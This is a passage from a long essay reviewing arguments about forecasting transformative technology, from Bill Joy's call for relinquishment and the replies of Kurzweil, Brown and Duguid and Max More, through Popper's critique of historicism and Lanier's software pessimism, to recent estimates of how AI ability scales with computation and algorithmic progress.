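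John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, gave examples. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted that uranium would soon heat and light every home. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but about 100 were running by then. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and consumers turned against it.

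Brown and Duguid also saw a warning in Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued in 1798 that population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically. On his assumptions, the population would have multiplied 256 times by 2000 while food production rose ninefold. Population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. They blamed his method, which projected two curves forward as though people would not respond. They made the same objection about replicating machines, because replication always depends on an environment, and people can change that environment, as they did with sanitation and quarantine against disease.

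These examples are good evidence against forecasting a technology's spread from its technical promise, but weaker evidence against Joy. Protesters and consumers kept nuclear reactors out of homes because a reactor needs customers, permits and tolerant neighbours, none of which a person needs to cause a catastrophe. Brown and Duguid partly answered this by arguing that modern laboratories are closely connected, so researchers can check each other's work, trace a release and share countermeasures. That helps more against carelessness in an established laboratory than against someone working outside one.

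Some of their own technical forecasts have also held up better than others. They were right that nanotechnology had no detailed route from simulation to practice. They judged computer science to be almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, which present AI systems plainly exceed. They also cited robotics experts at a 2000 MIT conference who rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings as zero on a scale from zero to five.

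Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, estimated the odds of the kind of catastrophe Joy feared. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century, and he worried especially about what a few people, or even one, could do with biotechnology. He had also offered a public bet that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident, would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning no later than 31 December 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker later accepted the bet.

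Covid-19 easily met the bet's condition on numbers, with more than a million reported deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it passed naturally from animals to people. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about which happened, so the bet has no clear winner. Even a win for Rees would add little support to Joy's argument about small groups, because it would show that an accident in an established laboratory can kill millions, which is a serious but older danger. A single bet also could not have shown whether the yearly risk was one percent or ten.

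*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence from a randomised trial of whether AI systems help inexperienced people do practical laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 novices the same series of biological procedures. One group could consult AI models, while the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

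Joy had written that knowledge alone would enable people to use these technologies. In the trial, about 94 percent of participants failed despite having access to a great deal of knowledge, which suggests that a lack of manual skill and experience is still an obstacle. The trial is a limited measure of what AI adds, because with only nine successes it could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks. The models also dated from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. Finally, the participants were beginners with limited time, while Joy's argument requires only that a few trained and determined people succeed. A trial with novices cannot be used to estimate how many such people there are.

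### Defence or relinquishment

Joy considered defences before he proposed giving up any technologies. Drexler had suggested an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that this shield might attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would have similar faults, and he did not expect any of these shields to be ready in time.

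Kurzweil answered with the example of computer viruses, which he regarded as the first self-replicating entities with no biological part. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers developed defences, and he estimated the damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He replied to the objection that computer viruses don't kill by arguing that this strengthened his case. He reasoned that more people write viruses and society is relaxed about them because the stakes are low, and that society would respond far more intensely to something lethal.

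Kurzweil's reply assumes that the limit on defence is effort, but often it is time. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines within hours and restore lost files from a backup, whereas a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and deaths are irreversible. An average also hides the case that worried Joy. If a thousand outbreaks do little damage and the next one ends civilisation, the record up to that point will look like Kurzweil's.

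Joy cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed. In his account, the Americans reasoned that such weapons were hard to develop but easy to copy, so developing them would create new threats to the United States. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with commercial uses. Verification would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and trade secrets, and scientists willing to follow a code of conduct and report violations even when doing so would harm them personally.

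The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union also joined the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of it. Joy could reply that the treaty may still have kept other states from starting programmes, but his argument was about individuals and small groups, which are harder to inspect than a superpower.

Kurzweil thought it was impossible to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because it advances through countless separate projects to make things smaller. He argued that a ban would drive the research underground and leave the expertise to terrorists. He supported "fine-grained relinquishment", in which researchers would, for example, renounce physical machines that can replicate in a natural environment, or build replicators that stop working without instructions from a secure central server.

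Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less than their public roles implied. Joy wanted to give up "certain kinds of knowledge", not all genetic engineering, and he thought rice modified to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. Kurzweil said they disagreed about how finely to draw the line between what to give up and what to keep. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, reports that Joy's article introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and that one of them, ETC, drew the line broadly, calling for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

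The philosopher Max More argued against relinquishment in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He doubted that six billion people would agree to renounce technologies with such large medical and military benefits. If only the cautious gave them up, the reckless would have them to themselves, so he wanted open societies to develop them faster and put more work into defences. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, similarly argues that attempts to block nanotechnology research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups that might have built countermeasures.

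This argument is strong if defenders gain more from faster research than attackers do. Joy believed the opposite, that destructive uses of nanotechnology are far easier to create than constructive ones. Neither Joy nor More supported his view with measurements, and the answer probably differs from one technology to the next. Extrapolating computing power doesn't help settle the question, since cheaper computing serves both sides.

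More also objected on moral grounds. People die every day of diseases that the new technologies might cure, and he counted those deaths among the harms of Joy's caution. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, he argued, it might still be the wrong choice for anyone who values the search for knowledge and the effort to transcend human limits. Joy thought a high risk of extinction was reason enough to give up the pursuit of near-immortality, and no forecast could settle their disagreement on this point.

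Scientists have since proposed a relinquishment of roughly the kind on which Joy and Kurzweil could agree. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists (Adamala and colleagues) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Nobody can make one yet, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. The group, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

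The proposal leaves most related research unrestricted, because individual mirror molecules may be useful as medicines and cannot reproduce. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed where to set the limit, since some components with legitimate uses would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. Mirror bacteria are an unusually easy case for restriction because no company earns money from them and no army depends on them, whereas the technologies Joy wanted to restrict already had customers when he wrote.

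## The case that the growth of knowledge cannot be forecast

Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about what to do, but both thought they could see far enough ahead to give advice. An older line of criticism holds that nobody can see that far, because technology depends on discoveries, and nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it. Vinge's 1993 essay gives a reason to distrust forecasts, although it also makes a confident one.

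### Predicting an event but not its consequences

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he claimed that existing models would then fail. These claims are consistent, because one can predict when something will happen without being able to predict what will follow.

The date still depends on the models holding until then. Vinge recognised this, and expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s if he was wrong, either because the highest estimates of the brain's computing power were right or because machines cannot think at all. He thought progress would slow because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Computing power per dollar kept rising, so this possible evidence against him did not appear. The rise does not confirm his date, however, because engineers improved chips for decades without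 a thinking machine to help them.

He was less consistent about the aftermath. He said he had only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two later. Yet he also thought that developments once expected in "a million years" would probably come within the next century, and that the human era would end soon after superhuman intelligence appeared. Both are forecasts about the period in which his models were supposed to fail. A weaker version of his claim, that we may be able to predict the broad direction of events from the mechanism but not the details, avoids this problem.

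Vinge had made a bolder claim in 1983. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he considered the singularity more certain than the technical process that would cause it, which he said could not yet be predicted but was "not important". Critics who doubt that anyone can forecast knowledge think this process is what matters.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against predicting history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the belief that history follows laws or trends from which its future course can be predicted, and Karl Marx was one of his main targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out his reasoning in five steps:

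1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism, which aims at such a theory, fails.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper found this step convincing on its own, because people cannot know today what they will only learn tomorrow. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

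This argument is persuasive about the content of a discovery, because anyone who could have explained in 1900 how a transistor works would already have had the main idea. But it does not follow that nobody can predict how fast a measurable quantity will improve. Someone halfway through a crossword may correctly estimate when she will finish without knowing the missing answers. Step 3 therefore follows only for events that depend on what people learn, not on how quickly they learn it.

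Popper accepted that his argument does not rule out all social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. In McDonough's example, a forecaster might estimate how a specified tax cut would affect growth over the next year, but not over the next fifty.

Forecasts can also change what they describe. Marx predicted that capitalism would collapse in revolution, but McDonough points out that capitalists could read his books and change their practices to prevent it. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that Moore's law, by contrast, had predicted the development of chips so well partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. He concluded that its success in one industry was no reason to apply it to biology or the study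 of the mind, where no one had organised research around such a target.

### Why a trend is not a law

Popper's distinction between trends and laws is a separate objection. One law is that a thread breaks whenever it carries more weight than it can bear. A trend describes what has happened in a particular place and period, and it lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints Popper's example of a trend Marx observed, the accumulation of machinery and other means of production. Popper doubted that it would continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He accused historicists of failing to imagine conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear.

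He also objected that the evolution of life, or of a human society, is a single process, so nobody can test a supposed law of its development on a second case. Carefully observing one caterpillar would not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is open to both objections, since it describes a single history that runs from the first cells to computers. But Kurzweil offers a cause for the trend, and Popper agreed that some trends can be explained. If better tools speed up the making of still better tools, the trend should last as long as investors keep paying, customers keep buying and further improvement is physically possible. His forecast is therefore conditional, and its reliability depends on how well he can judge whether those conditions will hold.

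Past forecasts show how much the conditions matter. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on coal output, which had doubled about every ten years since 1840. Fisher and Severini report that he extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The world mined roughly 0.8 billion tonnes of coal in 1900. If output had kept doubling every ten years, it would have reached over 3 trillion tonnes in 2020, about three times all known reserves. Actual output that year was about ten times that of 1900.

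Gordon Moore's forecast did much better. In 1965 he predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The industry stayed close to that pace for decades, using methods he had not described, such as printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which reached mass production only around 2019. A forecast of a rate can therefore succeed even if the forecaster does not know which inventions will sustain it, or names the wrong ones, as Joy did with molecular circuits.

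Coal output and computing power had both grown steadily for decades, so the shape of the curve could not have shown which trend would last. One likely reason the growth in computing power lasted is that chip makers could use smaller components, new materials or better designs, and progress in one could make up for delays in another. If superhuman intelligence requires a discovery that has no substitute, the general rate of progress is little help in predicting when that discovery will happen.

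*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) discusses a forecast based on little more than a rate of progress. The forecast comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers. Paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, the link might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

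That date does not follow from the two measurements. Speech at 150 words a minute, with five letters to a word, is 750 letters a minute, or 150 times the 2006 speed.

| Way of extending the trend | Result |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 11 months, as from 2002 to 2006 | Speed of speech by 2013 |
| Adding 9.5 bits a minute each year, as from 2002 to 2006 | About 22 letters a minute in 2020 |
| Doubling every 23 months | Speed of speech in 2020 |

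Only the last row yields the date stated in the minutes, and its doubling time is close to that of Moore's law. This supports Nordmann's suspicion that the minutes implicitly relied on Moore's law.

Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported in 2021 that a paralysed man produced 90 characters a minute by trying to write by hand. In 2023 they reported 62 words a minute from a woman who tried to speak. Progress was much faster than a straight-line extrapolation, but it missed the 2020 forecast by a wide margin.

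Nordmann did not foresee how it would happen either. He thought the main obstacle was the concentration patients needed to send each bit, and that removing it would require knowing far more about how thoughts correspond to brain processes. The Stanford researchers largely avoided that obstacle by decoding the movements patients were trying to make, which does not require reading their thoughts. Popper's point about unknown discoveries therefore counts against confident pessimistic forecasts as well as optimistic ones.

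### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann objects mainly to how people use such forecasts. He says they typically start by supposing that some technology might be possible and end by demanding immediate attention to its consequences. For example, they argue that if molecular manufacturing could arrive within 20 to 50 years, then society must prepare for an age of global abundance. In doing so, they drop the "if" and treat a remote possibility as a present problem.

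His clearest example is ageing. One can reasonably say that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Some advocates go much further and treat anyone who questions immortality research as complicit in killing, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Nordmann thinks ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that attention to imagined futures leaves less of it for technologies already in use. His example is deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes can change a patient's movements and mood at the flick of a switch. He also objects to shifting the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence is making a big assumption that could well be false, so the alternative deserves consideration. Nordmann replied that failing to prove something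 impossible is not a reason to take it seriously. With global warming, he noted, people did not develop an ethics for life under water, but first established that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

Nordmann also argued in a 2008 article that technological progress has not accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in those years. He was born in 1956 and thought his own lifetime had brought far less. Readers responded with long lists of newer inventions, and one objected that the result depends on which inventions he selects. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to Kurzweil's milestones.

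Two decades later, two of Nordmann's examples of premature concern, indefinite lifespans and general-purpose molecular manufacturing, are still speculative. But lawmakers now have to deal with versions of another, the question of how criminal law should treat machines that act on their own. Nordmann's test for a reasonable extrapolation was whether it underlies research that someone is currently funding. By that test, the criminal law question would have become a higher priority as money flowed into AI.

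The usual reply to Nordmann is that people can prepare for something without believing it likely. Homeowners insure against fire although they don't expect one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues similarly that even a small chance of a singularity would make it worth thinking about how to influence the result. In its simplest form, preparation is worthwhile when

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss, r is the share of the loss that preparation would prevent and C is the cost. Suppose that the chance is one in a thousand, the loss is $10 trillion and preparation would prevent one percent of it. Spending up to $100 million would then be justified.

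This reply defeats any general objection to thinking about unlikely events, because people who buy insurance always know that the event may not happen. It gives less support to speculation about a technology that nobody knows how to build, since r may be close to zero until the design is clearer. It also requires some estimate of p. If mere possibility were enough, a sufficiently terrible story would justify almost any expense, and people would have no way to choose between rival stories.

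The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position, accepting that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He classes it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics, which would allow people to study a possible future without immediately deriving duties from it.

### Probabilities without comparable cases

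Nobody can estimate the probability of a singularity from past cases, as an insurer does with fires, because there are no past singularities on record. According to a 2017 article in The Philosophers' Magazine, no one can say whether utopia or annihilation is more likely, because estimating probabilities requires data and some fixed parameters, and neither is available for a world radically different from the present one. The historian Michael Bess similarly objects in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that nobody can verify or falsify a story about the destiny of the universe without seeing the whole of history from outside.

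The argument about probabilities holds only if nothing carries over from the old world to the new, so that no evidence could bear on the outcome. But a real singularity might leave much in place. Machines would still need energy and obey the laws of physics, and the choices of the people who built the first ones might still matter. Evidence about any of these could show that one outcome is more likely than another, even if it could not support a precise figure. Ignorance also does not make the two outcomes equally likely.

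Chalmers offers an argument that does not need a record of earlier singularities. He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
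3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, or active prevention. The conclusion is that AI++ will eventually arrive unless a defeater prevents it. He supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it faster. He does not rely on hardware trends, because he considers software the main bottleneck. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

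An argument of this form can be evaluated one premise at a time. The third premise depends on whether a gain in intelligence produces a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers considers how it might fail: a 10 percent gain might lead to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Multiplying these gains together,

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

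gives a total that never exceeds about 1.21. Intelligence would then level off 21 percent above its starting point, after infinitely many generations of improvement.

Chalmers's argument still relies partly on extrapolation, because he supports the second premise by observing that new computer products soon become obsolete. He also does not answer the question about utopia and annihilation, because he concludes only that superintelligence will arrive. Estimating whether the result would be good would require further premises about what such machines would do and whether people could control them.

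Engineers face a milder version of this problem when they estimate the risk of a new machine from what they know about its parts. After the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle had ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two were lost. The engineers had been roughly right despite a short flight record, but an outsider at the time would have had to choose between estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand. For a singularity, even the parts are unfamiliar, so a careful estimate should cover a wide range.

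### Heaven, hell and prevail

In *Radical Evolution* (2005), the *Washington Post* reporter Joel Garreau described three scenarios for a world transformed by genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology, rather than make a single forecast. In the heaven scenario, which he associated with Kurzweil, accelerating technology ends disease, poverty and perhaps death. In the hell scenario, represented by Joy, the same acceleration lets accidents or malicious people destroy much of humanity or the living world.

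Both scenarios assume that the technological curve largely determines what happens to people. Garreau rejects this in his third scenario, prevail. He drew on Lanier for the idea that people have often muddled through crises in unexpected ways, and that the number and quality of connections between people measure progress better than the speed of their computers. In this scenario, history has reversals and surprises, and technology may advance quickly without determining how people use it.

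Scenarios are compatible with Popper's objection because they don't require anyone to know future discoveries or to assign probabilities without data. They also help planners look for measures that would be useful in more than one future. Better monitoring of infectious disease, for instance, would save lives whether the next outbreak came from a laboratory or an animal.

Scenarios as broad as Garreau's three cover almost anything that could happen, so later events can hardly prove them wrong. They also do not show how to divide a limited budget between preparing for the heaven scenario and the hell scenario. Scenario planners try to reduce these problems by naming early signs of each future. For example, if a scenario predicts that small groups will soon be able to engineer dangerous organisms, researchers can test how much such groups can do now.

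## Lanier's case that software does not keep pace with hardware

Jaron Lanier, whose ideas Garreau borrowed for the prevail scenario, doubted forecasts of machine intelligence for a more specific reason than Popper's. He thought that programmers were not learning to write better software nearly as fast as hardware was improving.

### Cybernetic totalism

Lanier used the name "cybernetic totalism" for a set of beliefs that he thought many leading technologists shared:

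1. Patterns of information provide the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or doesn't matter.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, explains all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will transform or end human life, perhaps around 2020.

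Several of these beliefs are philosophical, and Lanier admitted that such disputes depend partly on taste and faith. He asked readers to judge separately his claim that people who expect a cataclysm confuse the ideal computers of theory with real ones. Real computers break down for reasons that people cannot always trace, and they are hard to improve.

Harvey Blume, who reviewed the essay in The American Prospect, thought its most distinctive feature was Lanier's opposition to any all-embracing theory. He complained that other readers preferred to haggle over practical matters. But those matters are the important ones for a forecast.

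### Why faster computers ran slower programs

Around 1990, a program on Lanier's laptop took about an hour to index his files so he could search their contents. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop, but the same job took all night. He joked that software follows a "reverse Moore's Law", becoming slower and more bloated as hardware improves. He conceded that this was a little unfair, because speech recognition and translation had improved.

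Part of Lanier's explanation is that the work a program must do often grows faster than the size of the problem. If a program compares every item on a list with every other item, doubling the list roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so a computer a million times faster can handle a list only about a thousand times as long in the same time. If each extra item doubles the work, the faster computer can handle only about 20 more items.

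The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them, which created a bottleneck. Large programs accumulate old code written for other purposes, and the pieces conflict in small ways. Lanier called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends", meaning that a single mistake can stop a whole program. Programmers in a hurry make this worse by taking shortcuts that make the code harder for the next person to work on. Moore's law adds to the hurry because each generation of chips creates demand for new versions of software.

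Lanier did not know whether these faults came from human error or from the nature of software, and he thought the answer mattered a great deal. He took layered systems as a hint that the faults might be intrinsic, because in every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change very much. Germs, for instance, quickly evolve resistance to a drug, but they would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He applied this to colleagues who imagined that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, might grow until it had an insight and rewrote its own operating system.

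### Why he expected neither paradise nor catastrophe

The futures Kurzweil and Joy described both require excellent software. Before a machine can design its successor, someone has to write the program that starts the process, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. The engineered epidemics Joy described would require programs that cheaply predict the effects of genetic changes. Lanier thought biotechnology companies were instead building databases and models that could not exchange data, so researchers would have to transfer it themselves.

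Lanier thought poor software would also hold back cures. He expected near-immortality to be cheap if software became much better and expensive if it did not, and he thought cheap immortality would arrive together with cheap biological weapons. He therefore called the irritating faults of computers "the best insurance our species has" for long-term survival. If hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, he predicted "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would work to keep computers running.

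Bad software protects people less well than Lanier suggested. A medical treatment has to be safe for nearly every patient, whereas an attacker can fail any number of times and needs to succeed only once. Bad software would therefore probably delay the cures Kurzweil predicted for longer than the epidemics Joy warned of.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of specialists focused on current difficulties to underestimate how much their field will advance. He denied that complex software must be brittle, arguing that programs that land aircraft and monitor hospital patients rarely fail. But these programs are expensive and do narrow jobs, and Lanier had already conceded that engineers could make software nearly reliable at great expense.

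Kurzweil blamed slow response times on users, who keep asking for new functions. He argued that if they were content with the existing functions, faster chips would soon remove the delays. He invited Lanier to try a day of modern work on a fifteen-year-old computer.

Kurzweil also argued that software had become much better for its price. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program that knew 1,000 words, required three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program knew 100,000 words, required five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. But by his own formula, a dollar bought nearly 5,000 times as much computing in 2001 as in 1985, and the example doesn't show how much of the gain came from better programs and how much from faster machines.

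His evidence about programmers is more direct. He said that with modern tools, three or four of his employees could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. He estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled about every year.

With these figures, Kurzweil concedes much of Lanier's point. He expected the software of human intelligence by about 2030. From 2001 until then, programmers' productivity would grow about 28-fold if it doubled every six years, while the computing power available for the same money would grow more than 500 million-fold if it doubled every year. Ordinary programming would fall further behind hardware every year, so Kurzweil needed another source of designs.

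He thought the brain would provide it. He expected researchers to have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. Lloyd Watts, a hearing researcher, had already modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound. When Watts used his models as the first stage of a speech recogniser, it could pick out one speaker against background noise.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple. He estimated that the human genome, without its repetitions, contains about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word. Most of the brain's complexity arises later, as its connections organise themselves through experience. Programs that organise themselves, such as neural networks, could likewise become complex without programmers writing every rule and possibly making mistakes. The size of the genome suggests that the instructions for building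 a brain can be short, but short instructions may still be hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find these.

### From operations per dollar to intelligence

In a postscript on his disagreement with Kurzweil, Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, wrote that computers were getting bigger and faster, but that "it doesn't directly follow that computer science is also improving exponentially." The point is a general one. A trend in one quantity forecasts another only if someone has shown a stable relation between them. Write A for a machine's ability and F for the number of operations available to it:

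A = f(F)

To work out A for 2030 from F, a forecaster needs to know f and to know that f will stay the same when F is far larger than anyone has tried.

Lanier accused Kurzweil of choosing milestones to fit his curves. He also gave an example of a trend that continued without bringing the predicted result. In 1966 *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 machines would be so productive that no American would have to work for a living. According to Lanier, productivity kept growing exponentially, but people went on working.

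In 2000 nobody had measured f for intelligence. Kurzweil and Moravec had estimated how much hardware would be enough for a machine with the right program, not how much ability a given amount of hardware produces with the programs people know how to write.

### How machine learning changed the relation

In modern machine learning, programmers write a fairly short program that defines a neural network, a large set of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, the computer uses the network to predict the next word in a text, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After it has done this for an enormous amount of text, most of the system's ability is in parameters set by training rather than by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly lists computation, algorithms and data as the three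 inputs to progress.

This avoids much of the obstacle Lanier described, because engineers can make a network a thousand times larger without writing a thousand times as much code. Kurzweil was right to look to self-organising programs, but he was less successful in predicting where their designs would come from, since today's language models owe little to detailed models of brain regions.

Researchers can now also estimate f. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They assumed that, among models built with the same methods and data, ability rises with the logarithm of the computation used in training:

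A = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b rises as algorithms improve. If b stays fixed, exponential growth in computation produces only linear growth in ability on this scale.

The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, which the company Meta develops, and got an average of 0.168. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1.60 on their scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 2.65. To produce that gain of 1.05 with computation alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

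e^(1.05/0.168) ≈ 520

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would need about 15 years to get 520 times as much computation, but OpenAI did so in less than two and a half years. Larger budgets and better algorithms account for the difference.

The relation is also much less certain than the hardware trend. The three Llama families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20. The same gain would require 190 times as much computation at the highest value and about 6,300 times as much at the lowest. Someone who knew the future price of computing exactly could still be wrong by many years about when a given level of ability would be reached.

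### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a system needs each year to reach the same performance. If the requirement falls to a third, progress is threefold. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms together increase effective computation about tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.5 and spending a factor of 2.5, which leaves about 2.7 for algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for less than a fifth of the growth, so a forecaster who extended only Kurzweil's curve would have missed most of it.

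The factor for algorithms is the hardest to measure. The table includes three of the earlier estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and two estimates from December 2025. One of the December estimates is from Ho and colleagues. The other is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

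| What the estimate measures | Progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Computation to classify images at a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Price of answering graduate-level science questions at a fixed accuracy, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Computation to train a model of fixed ability, Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
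| Computation to match an ability that others have already reached, MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. With k at 0.168, that implies a yearly gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it can change the gain greatly. The first two Llama families gave gains of about fivefold and fourfold, and the third gave about twentyfold. The researchers distrusted the last figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

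MIRI's estimate is based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it uses the models that had reached that level with the least training computation so far. The slopes of the lines through these models imply 60-fold progress a year if the author weights the slopes by judgement, and 16-fold if the author takes their median. The figure in the table is the author's expectation for the following year. It describes how quickly developers can catch up with an existing ability, which may be easier than extending the frontier. Newer models may also be better tuned to the tests, and some do more computation while answering, which a count of training computation leaves out.

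Software may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The benefit of a better algorithm can therefore grow with a developer's computing power, which makes it hard to separate progress in software from growth in hardware.

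At the frontier, computation still seems to matter more than better algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress there mainly to an almost 5,000-fold increase in training computation, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithmic improvements that developers shared. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability, so proprietary methods may matter a great deal.

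All the central estimates in the table are well above both the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware and Kurzweil's six-year doubling of software productivity, which amounts to 12 percent a year. In machine learning, software has probably more than kept pace with hardware, contrary to what Lanier expected. The estimates are weaker evidence against his complaint about reliability, because a system can reach the same test score with less computation and still fail unpredictably in use.

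### More code and a little more software

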